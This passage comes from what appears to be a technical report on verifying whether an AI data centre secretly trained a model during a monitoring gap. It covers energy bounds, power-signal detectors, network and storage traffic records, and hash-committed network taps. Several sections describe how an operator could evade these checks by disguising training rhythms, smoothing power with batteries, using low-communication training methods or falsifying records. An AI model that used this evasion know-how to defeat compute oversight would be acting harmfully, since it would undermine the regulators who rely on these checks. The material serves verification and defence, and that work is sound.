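The realistic ceiling for the gap was 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the number of chips, the length of the gap and a utilisation of 40%. With a β of 0.66, the formula allows up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden computation. This is above the ceiling because the formula assumes hidden work can run at the chip's peak rate, which real training does not reach. At this β, the verifier learns nothing from the energy records about the amount of hidden computation beyond what the chip count already showed.

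Re-running the declared work would bring the figure to 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the ceiling. That is also below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the margin is too small to be reassuring because the constants come from a different chip.

The figure of 1.5 × 10^24 would be much more useful. It is about 15% of the EU threshold and less than half the amount at which someone who modifies a model can take on a provider's obligations. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would need almost 11 hours to do that much training. That amount is still about 3,000 times the computation used for the Tülu fine-tuning stage, so even the tightest checks could not rule out a significant change to an existing model.

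The choice between the first two rows is harder for an H100 than for an A100. Kimpson and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that hidden work is 16-bit, because training a leading model with 8-bit whole numbers is impractical. But the H100 also supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are better suited to training. Parshall uses the H100's faster 8-bit rate to estimate how many chips a secret training run would need. A cautious verifier should therefore not assume that hidden work on H100s was limited to the 16-bit rate.

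Energy records are more helpful for checking the number of chips. An eight-GPU H100 server is rated at a maximum of 10.2 kW, and Parshall estimates that it normally draws about 80% of that, or 1 kW per GPU. According to Vercellino and colleagues, computing equipment can use up to 90% of a site's total load, with cooling and power equipment using the rest. On those figures, the example site would draw about 110 MW when busy. Another 10,000 H100s that the operator had not declared would add about 11 MW. If the declared chips were already running near full power, the total would be more than they could plausibly use. If they were only partly busy, the extra load would be harder to notice.

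### A site declared switched off

Energy use is much more informative if the operator says that the chips were off. There is then no declared work whose energy use could vary, and the chips should not draw even idle power. If the operator is honest, the site uses power only for things such as lighting, security and some pumps. A low reading therefore tightly limits how much computation could have taken place, and a high one needs an explanation.

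Suppose the billing meter shows that the example site drew an average of 2 MW during the 72 hours, or 144 MWh in total. If cooling was efficient and all the energy went to training, it could have powered about 1,800 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. That is enough computation to fine-tune a model but not enough to train a large new one.

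This conclusion does not depend much on the assumed efficiency. Even if every joule had gone into 16-bit arithmetic at the A100's minimum of 0.76 pJ per operation, with nothing for idle power, cooling or the rest of the server, the total would be 6.8 × 10^23 operations, about 7% of the threshold. Newer chips would raise the realistic estimate. Parshall calculates that some liquid-cooled Blackwell servers need roughly half as much power as H100s for the same computing capacity. The same power would then run the equivalent of about 3,600 H100s instead of 1,800, and the total would still be less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

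Chips that are idle but still powered provide much weaker evidence. In the A100 tests, a cold chip with no program loaded drew about 63 watts, and the idle reading rose as high as 96 watts just after heavy work. Because of this uncertainty, the formula can't rule out use of up to 0.17 of the chip's capacity, even with no declared work. For the example site, that would be about 4.5 × 10^24 operations in 72 hours. An operator who must interrupt monitoring for maintenance, and wants to be able to prove afterwards that no training took place, should therefore cut the power to the racks.

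A meter for the whole site is less useful if only some of the racks are off. Suppose 90,000 chips are off and 10,000 are serving customers. The uncertainty about the 10,000 remains, and their varying power use could hide a few racks the operator secretly left on. Separate meters for each building or row would help. Their readings should add up to the main meter's, apart from small losses, so a larger difference may reveal equipment that none of them covers.

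Such comparisons can be very precise. Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech. After correcting for constant differences, the readings agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, although each meter was rated for an accuracy of only 0.5%. In practice, normal variation in other equipment's power use limits detection. At a meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary daytime changes were larger than the 26 kW that switching on 16 H100s and their cooling would add. At night, the same 26 kW was seven to eight times the usual variation. Power use should vary even less at a data centre that is really off.

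Utilities already use this approach to find stolen electricity. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its network to work out where the electricity was going, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW, similar to 16 H100s. Like a verifier checking a shutdown, BC Hydro was looking for unexpected energy use and did not need to know what the electricity was for.

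The strongest objection an inspector could face is that the electricity came from a source the inspector did not measure. A site can run on generators while its utility meter shows nothing, as happened during CoreWeave's power failure in October 2026. Running all 100,000 chips for 72 hours would take about 8,000 MWh. Diesel generators produce roughly 4 kWh per litre, so they would burn about two million litres. Deliveries of that much fuel would be hard to conceal, but a gas pipeline would supply a site continuously without lorries. The verifier therefore needs fuel and generator records as well as a reading from every grid connection.

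A shutdown during only part of the gap is also useful, because the billing meter shows when the power fell and when it returned. If the example site drew almost nothing for 55 of the 72 hours, and the verifier could rule out other power sources, the chips could have trained a model for at most 17 hours. The ceiling would fall from 1.0 × 10^25 to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

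## What the shape of the power signal says about the kind of work

A chip can use the same amount of energy training a model as serving one, so a verifier cannot distinguish the two by total energy. The verifier can learn more from how power rises and falls over time. Three studies from September to November 2026 examined this signal. Two used a sensor on the cable that feeds a single GPU, and one simulated a meter for a whole site.

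### Why training pulses and serving does not

Chips draw more power during the arithmetic of a training step than while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that the arithmetic takes up 55% to 80% of each step and that power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Both figures come from published measurements of GPUs and data centres. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes deeper drops, in which a site's power falls from near its maximum towards the idle level within seconds when the chips synchronise or save a checkpoint, and recovers just as quickly.

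The pulse is visible from outside because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 200 watts. The site's power varies by 2 MW if they move in step, but only by about 20 kW if they vary independently, because most of the variation then cancels out and the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

Serving has no common timing. The software adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the work per step keeps changing. New prompts arrive at random, and each causes a short burst of power use while the chips process it.

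A sensor on one chip picks up much less of this rhythm. A single A100 varied by only a few watts out of about 370 while training, because it had no other chips to wait for. Single-chip studies therefore rely on finer details within each training step.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power draw if a hostile state was trying to mislead the verifier. They thought it would be more feasible if the verifier could get correctly labelled examples through temporary access to the operator's code. The 2026 results are more encouraging, though no study has yet tested its detector against an opponent with a state's resources.

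### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of an H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, during serving and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 other conditions, including scientific computing and an idle chip. This gave them 930 five-second recordings.

Their classifier first distinguishes AI work from other computing, then training from serving. It uses 30 measures of the signal's pattern, mostly the strength of its fluctuations at different frequencies, and does not use the overall size of the current. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data.

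The optimiser step was the easiest part of training to recognise. Its speed depends more on the chip's memory than on its arithmetic, so power drops briefly in a characteristic way. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser step, so the 97% figure doesn't cover a short fragment of a slower run that falls between two such steps.

A slower probe would also work. Accuracy changed little when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, which is still far more than an ordinary power meter records.

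They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When the classifier was given examples of three disguises and tested on the fourth, it detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. In the hardest case it detected 48% to 88%, and an extra check for the optimiser step raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the 72-hour gap at the example site of 100,000 H100s, this would cut the useful training from about 10^25 FLOP to roughly 3 to 7 × 10^24.

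The biggest limitation is that all the recordings come from one GPU. Other chips may behave differently, and protecting a probe on each one would probably require a continuous presence at the site. An accuracy of 97% is also too low for the verifier to act on every five-second result. A 72-hour gap contains 51,840 such periods per chip, and a 3% error rate would produce about 1,600 wrong answers. A practical monitor has to combine many periods before raising an alarm.

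### Comparing the current with declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a monitor that does this. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. Without any examples of training, its detector learned what the declared work looked like, which was generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle, and flagged anything different. Hidden training is harder to disguise from such a detector than from a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's, because it has to resemble the particular work that the operator declared, rather than just look unlike training.

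The detector scored how unusual each five-second period was, with a new period starting every second. It flagged any period that scored above a threshold, which was set at the score that 5% of periods in separate recordings of declared work exceeded. An alarm started when the detector had flagged three of the last five periods.

The main test used recordings from one day, which contained 192 episodes of training hidden within declared serving. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. Recordings ended during four of them, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay between the start of training and a new alarm was 3.0 seconds.

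The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. Less than half an hour of declared serving was tested, with no false alarms, but with so little data the true rate during serving could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour at the example site. As with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, only alarms from many chips together would be informative.

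An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, so a scientific simulation that the operator forgot to declare would look as suspicious as training. The study compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but is not proof of a violation.

Training-based classifiers have a different weakness. A verifier who took one from another laboratory would not know in advance whether to expect false alarms or missed runs. When the study applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector to its own recordings, the version that had learned from disguised training caught all the hidden runs in the comparison, but it also labelled every period of prompt reading as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed the hardest hidden run completely.

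The study used one GPU and one small model with 168 million weights. A real operator may serve dozens of models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them. The study also fixed its disguises in advance, so it did not test the monitor against an operator who had studied it and adapted.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

This kind of monitor is only as good as its reference recordings of declared work. One part of these recordings trains the detector to recognize declared work, and the other sets the threshold for flagging.

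Inspectors may leave out a kind of work by mistake. When idle time was missing from both parts, the detector classified it as foreign and stayed in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor misses hidden training, and no extra alarms on declared work reveal the failure. If the training appears in the recordings used to teach the detector, the detector learns to classify it as normal. Training in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold produces high scores and raises the threshold, which is set so that 95% of those recordings pass. When training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor entirely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect.

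An honest mistake can cause the same silent failure. In another test, the recordings used to teach the monitor contained no idle time, but those used to set its threshold did. Idle time scored high, which pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared serving or idle time.

A verifier can check for this by running a known training job and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every period of known training, while the monitor with the idle-time mistake flagged 0.17% of them. A monitor can pass this check and still miss hidden training. When the threshold recordings contained about 5% training, the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but could no longer detect the hardest hidden run. Some test jobs should therefore resemble the declared work as closely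 as hidden training might.

Inspectors should also watch the reference recordings being made and spread them over several days. In a smaller check, a reference recorded in about four minutes flagged 29% of ordinary serving on other days, compared with 11% during the rest of the same session.

Some of this work can wait until after a monitoring gap. If the probe kept recording while its connection was down, the verifier could record the declared work afterwards under supervision, test the monitor with known training, and then apply it to the stored readings. The signal from generating answers was stable over the study's five days, but a new model or software might require a new reference.

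Storage is a practical difficulty. At two bytes per reading, 72 hours of the original signal would take about 104 GB per chip, or 10 million GB for the example site. Saving only the 25 measures that the detector uses, once a second, would take about 26 MB per chip, but the verifier could not later try a different method on the original signal.

### One meter for a whole site

A single meter on the site's power supply would avoid the need for 100,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examined this option only in simulation. In the simulated site, one main job uses 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the main job as training or serving.

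A simple test for a fixed rhythm does poorly because real training speeds up and slows down. One overheating chip or congested link can lengthen every step for seconds to hours. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm didn't drift, but only 59% when it drifted slightly.

The study's detector tracks the rhythm as it drifts. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each and measures how strongly the power fluctuates in each piece at 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. The results can be plotted with time along the bottom, frequency up the side, and strong fluctuations shown as bright areas. Training appears as a bright line that moves up and down.

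The detector then searches for the path across the map that collects the most brightness with the fewest jumps between frequencies:

score = (brightness along the path − jumps between frequencies) ÷ number of pieces

The rhythm of a training run changes gradually, so a path traced through a spectrogram of the power signal can follow it with few jumps. Serving produces scattered bright spots, and the penalties for jumping between them keep the path's score low. Engineers developed this method for sonar, and physicists also use it to search for gravitational waves.

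With the threshold set so that 1% of the serving traces exceeded it, the detector found every training run with little or moderate drift and 96% of those with the largest drift tested. An approximation of the best possible test, which used the exact average spectra of the simulated workloads, found all of them.

The detector caught at least 95% of training runs in 43 of the 46 settings used to test eight kinds of disguise. The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. It did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In tests on a model with 30 million weights, disguised training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers adjusted the training settings.

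If the 93% figure held for large models, the operator of the example site could still perform about 10^25 FLOP in 72 hours, but the resulting model would be only as good as one trained ordinarily with 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has measured this figure at that scale.

The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the serving part themselves and have not compared it with real traces. The 1% false-alarm rate is therefore the least certain result. At a real site, a verifier would set the threshold from readings taken when nobody was training, which requires a trustworthy period before or after the gap.

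### How evidence builds up over a day

An operator who hides in 73% of five-minute periods can still be detected, because the study keeps a running total of evidence across periods, and a day has 288 of them.

For each period, the verifier works out p, the share of 5,000 known serving periods that scored at least as high. A small p means that serving would rarely produce such a score. The verifier converts it into a factor:

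factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

If p is 0.01, the factor is 5. If p is 0.64, an unremarkable result, the factor is about 0.6. The verifier multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five periods in a row with a p of 0.01, or 25 minutes, would be enough. Two periods would be enough if the run scored higher in both than all 5,000 serving periods.

For serving, the factors average about 1, so the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes that false alarms in different periods are independent. In 2,000 simulated days of serving, the product passed 1,000 three times. It might do so more often at a real site if, for example, the same cooling pump disturbed the signal all week.

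Against the strongest disguise, the method caught 44% of training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. More time would not have exposed most of the remaining 13%, because the evidence from them did not grow on average. Against the next strongest disguise, the method caught 68% within an hour and all within six hours. A two-hour gap may therefore be too short to expose disguised training, even if the meter kept working throughout.

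### How fine the record has to be

The site meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. If a meter takes one reading a second and the power also pulses once a second, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the power looks constant. In the simulation, detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, and at one every two seconds the detector did no better than chance. Averaging over a full second was just as harmful because it blends the high and low parts of the cycle. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

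These minimums apply to the range of rhythms in the simulation. The actual rhythm depends on the size of the run:

steps per second = operations per second ÷ (6 × weights × tokens per step)

At 40% utilisation, the example site performs about 4.0 × 10^19 operations a second. A model with 100 billion weights would complete one training step a second if each step used 66 million tokens. With a quarter as many tokens per step, it would complete four steps a second, and the meter would need to take at least eight readings a second. A model with four times as many weights, still using 66 million tokens per step, would take four seconds to complete each one, which is too slow for the range the detector searches. The verifier can extend that range to slower rhythms by analysing longer pieces of the power signal.

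Billing meters are too slow for this, since one 15-minute reading would cover about 900 training steps. Their data can still provide a hint, because training draws nearly constant power for days, while the power used for serving normally rises and falls with user demand. If a serving site's power usually falls at night but stayed level throughout a three-night gap, the verifier should ask why. The operator might have a good explanation, such as using spare chips for permitted work that can wait until night.

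| Record | Typical readings | Can it show a once-a-second rhythm? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One every 15 minutes or hour | No |
| Cluster telemetry, as at Lablup | One every 30 seconds | No |
| Telemetry in Rahman and Tajdari's tests | One a second | Not reliably from power alone |
| Dedicated site meter | Two or more a second | Yes |
| Continuous grid recorder | Varies, sometimes dozens a second | Probably, if the data still exist |

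Among instruments that a verifier did not have to install, grid recorders are the most promising source of finer data. Mughees and colleagues report that grid sensors in northern Virginia picked up a data centre load oscillating about 14.7 times a second. Measuring such an oscillation takes about 30 readings a second, many times more than the training detector requires. The likely cause was power equipment, not training. Investigators traced the oscillation to a single campus, but Mughees and colleagues note that grid operators often can't tell which of several neighbouring sites is responsible.

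New rules could solve that problem by putting recorders at each large site. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes a draft standard from August 2026 that would require recorders at the main transformers supplying a data centre. Owners would have to synchronise the recorders' clocks, provide the data on request and repair failed recorders. The draft covers sites of 50 MW or more, up from 20 MW in an earlier version, so a site with fewer than about 45,000 H100s could fall outside it. The comment period ran until 18 September, according to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026).

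The draft calls for both fault recorders and dynamic disturbance recorders. Fault recorders capture short events in great detail, but one that starts only when the grid has a fault would probably record nothing during an ordinary monitoring gap. Dynamic disturbance recorders are more useful if they run continuously. The existing NERC alert leaves the sampling rate to each site, so a verifier should check before a gap occurs whether the local recorder samples fast enough.

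Equipment logs inside the building are less likely to help. A backup power supply has to measure voltage and current very quickly, but its log usually keeps only alarms and occasional averages. It would be simpler for the verifier's own meter to store its readings. At two readings a second and four bytes each, 72 hours of readings would take about 2 MB. A small memory chip and a battery inside the meter could therefore preserve the record through a network failure or power cut.

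### Innocent loads that look like training

A regular pulse does not prove that anyone trained a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested five loads that were not training, including a scientific program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switched up and down, and serving with requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three detectors labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time.

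More readings or better software cannot fully solve this problem, because a detector that uses only the power trace will classify two kinds of work the same way if they produce the same trace. One of the five loads performed every part of training and then discarded the updated weights, so it produced no trained model but drew power just as real training would.

Real equipment also produces its own rhythms. Power management on a single A100 caused fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. Cooling pumps and power limits can create cycles in a similar range, according to Mughees and colleagues. Some ordinary serving also produces a regular power signal, for example when a company runs a model on a large stored set of documents and every chip processes a batch at the same time.

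The controllers on separate chips do not act in step, so their combined effect should be small at a large site. For stronger sources, the verifier could keep a list of rhythms known to come from each site's equipment. If the same pulse was present the week before the gap, when trustworthy records showed that the site was serving, it probably comes from something other than training. A strong pulse that began when monitoring failed and ended when it resumed would be much harder to explain.

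Rules that permit small training runs create another difficulty, because the detector may pick up a permitted fine-tuning job. The rhythm alone does not show how much computation the job used, and the total energy sets only a loose limit on that amount.

### Batteries and power smoothing

The absence of a pulse is also weak evidence against training if equipment between the chips and the meter evens out the load. A battery can supply extra power during the arithmetic and recharge during the exchange of gradients, so the site draws nearly constant power from the grid. Grid operators want data centres to smooth their loads, so a site may have such equipment for reasons unrelated to hiding training.

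Smoothing out half of the fluctuation around the training rhythm lowered detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90% or more near the middle of the range lowered it to between 45% and 63%. The researchers did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they expect that it would erase the signal at the site meter. The operator would have to pay for the equipment, the wear from charging and discharging at every training step, and the energy lost each time.

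The verifier can place a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the power still pulses. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the meters have to be there too, and the verifier loses much of the convenience of monitoring the whole site from one point.

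## What network and storage traffic records can show

A battery can hide a training run's power swings from the site's meter, but the chips still have to exchange the same amount of data. Network switches count that data, and storage systems log much of what the chips read and save. If the records from a monitoring gap survive, they can sometimes show that the chips did far less training than the upper limit for that period.

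### Which data move

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes three networks at a typical AI site. The compute network connects the chips to one another, the storage network connects them to the file system, and the boundary network carries traffic to and from outside the site. Some sites run two of these over the same switches.

During training, the chips combine their gradients over the compute network at every step. The training data arrive over the boundary network once, and the chips then read them from storage. The chips also write checkpoints to storage.

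During serving, prompts come in and answers go out across the boundary, and the chips rarely reload the weights from storage after starting up. Each copy of a large model occupies a group of dozens or hundreds of chips, which exchange a lot of data with each other during both training and serving. Groups pool their gradients only during training, so a record of the traffic between groups is much more useful for telling the two apart than a total for the whole compute network.

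### The 72-hour run in bytes

Suppose the operator of the example site used the 72-hour gap to train a model with 400 billion weights, spending 10^25 FLOP on it. At six operations per weight for each token, the amount of training text is:

tokens = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12

If each step used 16 million tokens, the run would take about 260,000 steps, or one a second for the whole gap. The 16 million figure is an assumption, and halving it would double the number of steps and therefore the gradient traffic.

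The gradients contain one number for every weight, so in a 16-bit format they take up 0.8 TB. At each step, every copy of the model sends its own gradients and receives the combined ones, a total of 1.6 TB (some common methods move more). If each copy occupied 256 chips, the site would hold about 390 copies, and they would exchange about 625 TB a second. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a standard unit of 256 chips whose links to other units could have a combined capacity of 25.6 TB a second. Each copy's gradients would use about 6% of that, so the network could carry them.

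The same source estimates that one of these units sends out about 96 MB a second when serving customers, about 1/17,000 of what it would exchange in training. This traffic goes to the outside world rather than to other groups.

| Data | Amount in 72 hours | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients exchanged by all copies | 160 million TB | Compute, between groups |
| Checkpoints, if saved hourly | 400 TB | Storage |
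| Training text | 17 TB | Boundary, possibly before the gap |
| Finished weights | 0.8 TB | Boundary, possibly after the gap or never |
| Answers to customers in normal serving | Up to 10,000 TB | Boundary |

Traffic in and out of the facility would look ordinary. At four bytes per token, all the training text would fit on a single 28 TB hard drive. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips of the H100's generation could send out up to 40 GB per second while serving. At that rate, the finished weights, at 0.8 TB, would equal 20 seconds of normal traffic. Their estimate is deliberately high because it assumes 200 bytes of formatting around each token. If the operator sent only two bytes per token, the weights would equal about half an hour of traffic, still less than 1% of the 72-hour total. A single transfer of that size to one address might stand out, but the operator could delay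 it, split it up, or use the model without moving it.

Storage traffic can give some evidence of training, because training runs save large checkpoints. A checkpoint includes the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, so for a model with 400 billion weights it could reach 5.6 TB, at 14 bytes a weight. Serving can also cause large transfers, since loading a 0.8 TB model onto 390 groups of chips takes about 310 TB, but these are mostly reads. Large writes at regular intervals would be harder to explain as serving. The operator could save less often, but would risk losing a lot of work, because Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of this size.

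### Measured traffic

The best measurements so far come from a very small test, in which Sarbakysh and Moskvin (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026) recorded the traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training a model with 8 billion weights produced an average of 1 to 3 GB a second, while generating text produced about 10 kB a second. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kB a second. An alarm set at 1 MB a second, or 2 GB in an hour, separated training from serving.

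Loading a model also set off the alarm, but loading is rare and the data flow only one way. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate traffic of about 100 GB a second for each server in training and 1 MB a second in serving.

The test used only four chips, so it could not reproduce how companies serve large models. A served model often spans many servers, and some operators use one set of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, which sends a lot of data between the two sets. An alarm on every server at such a site would probably go off constantly. The verifier has to know which servers belong to which group and measure the traffic between groups.

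### Sparse models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the weights. This reduces the arithmetic, but the copies must still pool gradients for all the weights. If the 400-billion-weight model used only 40 billion for each token, 10^25 FLOP would be enough for ten times as much text, about 170 TB. With 16 million tokens a step, the run would need ten steps a second, and each copy would exchange 16 TB a second, over 60% of the unit's capacity. The operator would probably choose larger steps to avoid this, but even with steps ten times as large, the traffic would equal the dense model's, so using a sparse model doesn't make the run less visible. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, a small sparse model produced about as much traffic as the dense one.

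Fine-tuning can produce much less network traffic. A popular method called LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the chips exchange gradients only for the added ones. If the added weights came to 1% of the model, each copy would exchange 16 GB a step instead of 1.6 TB. A small job might also fit within one group of chips and cause no traffic between groups.

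In reinforcement learning, the groups that generate answers have no gradients to pool. They occasionally need new weights, but that transfer resembles loading a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method. Low traffic between groups is therefore good evidence against a large conventional run, but not against changes to an existing model.

### Training with little communication

The calculation also assumes that the copies pool their gradients at every step. Researchers have been trying for years to avoid pooling this often, mostly so that companies can train on chips in different places. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compute how much each weight has changed, average these changes, and continue from the shared result.

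Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a basic version in which the two servers synchronised every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their alarm still detected it, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second, thousands of times the rate for serving text.

More advanced versions spread the exchange out or compress it. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which removes the large bursts. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need for the groups to keep pace. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and sends back the combined result. In tests at Google, the model had 24 fragments, and each group sent and received one per step.

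The resulting models scored about the same as conventionally trained ones, for dense models with up to 9 billion weights and for sparse models that used up to 3.8 billion per token. The links needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, partly because the chips kept computing during the exchange. A group that fails can copy the current state from another group when it returns, so such a run may leave fewer checkpoints in storage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method also worked for a model with 12 billion weights trained across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

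*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over ordinary internet connections. Participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200s, together trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, mainly by sending only the largest changes. The model scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, and differences in training data make the comparison rough. By the usual formula, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-twentieth as much as the 72-hour example.

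Applying the settings from both papers to the example gives a rough idea of how much traffic would remain:

| Method | Exchanged by each group per step | Exchanged by each group in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.6 TB | 415,000 TB |
| One of 24 fragments per step, as in Douillard and colleagues | 67 GB | 17,000 TB |
| Compressed updates every 30 steps, as in Lidin and colleagues | 0.7 GB | 190 TB |

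These figures assume that the methods work with 400 billion weights and 390 groups, far beyond what either paper tested. They also assume that each group receives a single combined update the same size as its own. Lidin and colleagues had every participant download the others' updates separately, and with 390 groups this would require about 140 GB a second for each group.

If the operator split the run between the example site and a distant one, the data they exchanged would cross the site's boundary. With the fragment method, the site would send about 33 GB a second, nearly as much as the highest estimate for serving, and anyone looking at the boundary records would notice. With compressed updates, it would send 0.36 GB a second, less than 1% of that estimate, which would be easy to overlook. The pattern might still reveal the run, since customers do not usually receive an 11 GB transfer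 every 30 seconds for three days. The other end of the connection may also have records. The participants in Lidin and colleagues' work exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an outside company that a verifier could ask for its logs.

### What ordinary equipment keeps

Every switch port and network card counts the bytes that pass through it. The device normally holds the count in working memory, so a restart resets the count to zero. An administrator can also clear it. Most large operators run software that reads the counters every few seconds or minutes and stores the readings on another machine.

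Many routers also produce flow summaries, which list the sender, receiver, start and end times, and number of bytes for each connection. The router sends them to a collecting server, often without checking that they arrive, so they can be lost in a network failure. On fast links, the router may examine only one packet in several thousand and estimate the rest, which is accurate enough for a large, steady transfer but can miss a small one. Operators collect these summaries mostly at the boundary, and the compute network may have only byte counters.

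| Record | How long it typically lasts | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Byte counter on a switch or network card | Until someone resets it | Usually starts again at zero |
| Stored counter readings | Weeks to months | Kept on another machine |
| Flow summaries | Days to months | Kept if they reached the collecting server |
| Storage access logs | Weeks to months, if switched on | Usually kept |
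| File sizes and dates | Until someone deletes or changes the file | Kept |
| Full copies of the traffic | Hours to days | Kept if saved to a drive |

How long traffic records are kept depends on the operator's settings. Full copies of the traffic are rare because they take up so much space. Cankaya notes that until May 2026, the strictest of four US logging tiers required civilian federal agencies to keep full copies for 72 hours. Under that rule, an agency could have deleted the traffic from the start of a 72-hour gap just as the gap ended.

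Byte counters are less detailed but can be very useful, because the verifier can turn the running total into a limit on the number of training steps:

steps ≤ increase in the counter ÷ bytes exchanged per step

Suppose the links between one group and the rest of the example site carried 1,000 TB during the gap. At 1.6 TB a step, that is enough for 625 steps of ordinary training, or about ten minutes of the run. With the fragment method, it is enough for 15,000 steps, or about four hours. With compressed updates, it is enough for the entire run five times over. A total well below 190 TB could still rule out compressed updates, and serving at the rates that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured would produce far less traffic than that.

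All of these records belong to the operator, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify their own monitor's readings. Comparing records makes this harder, because an operator who edited one would have to edit the others to match. The counters at the two ends of a cable should agree, and the amount of data the chips wrote, according to the storage logs, should be consistent with the drives' lifetime write totals.

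### Taps and hash commitments

Network taps solve part of this problem by recording hashes of the traffic as it passes, so that later changes to the data can be detected. The verifier holds only the hashes, and the operator keeps the underlying data. In Cankaya's 2026 draft, each tap hashes small batches of packets without interpreting their contents. An optical splitter gives the operator the same signal that the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that the verifier gets only hashes. The operator also keeps a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.

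When the verifier picks hashes to check, the operator loads the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the facility. Each party has its own computer there to check the data against the hashes and re-run the work. The computers release a short result only if they agree.

After a monitoring gap, the verifier can reanalyze old traffic records when better software appears. An operator who hid something in the traffic would therefore have to evade detection by future software as well as today's.

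Covering more packets with each hash saves storage but increases the amount of work that must be re-run to check it. One hash per packet would let the verifier check very small pieces of work, but the hashes from a 100,000-chip site would fill 200 million GB a year. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no space, but checking it would mean re-running the entire month. The operator's copy of the original data would be larger still, at up to 1.26 billion GB a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

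The number of samples the verifier needs depends on the undeclared share of the traffic, by the same formula as for inspecting chips. In the two-site example, the compressed updates would make up about 0.9% of the data leaving the site, and a random sample of about 500 hashes would have a 99% chance of including at least one from the updates. The finished weights alone would make up less than 0.01%, and the verifier would need about 60,000 hashes for the same chance of finding them. Both sample sizes assume that every hash covers the same amount of data and that the site was serving at the highest estimated rate.

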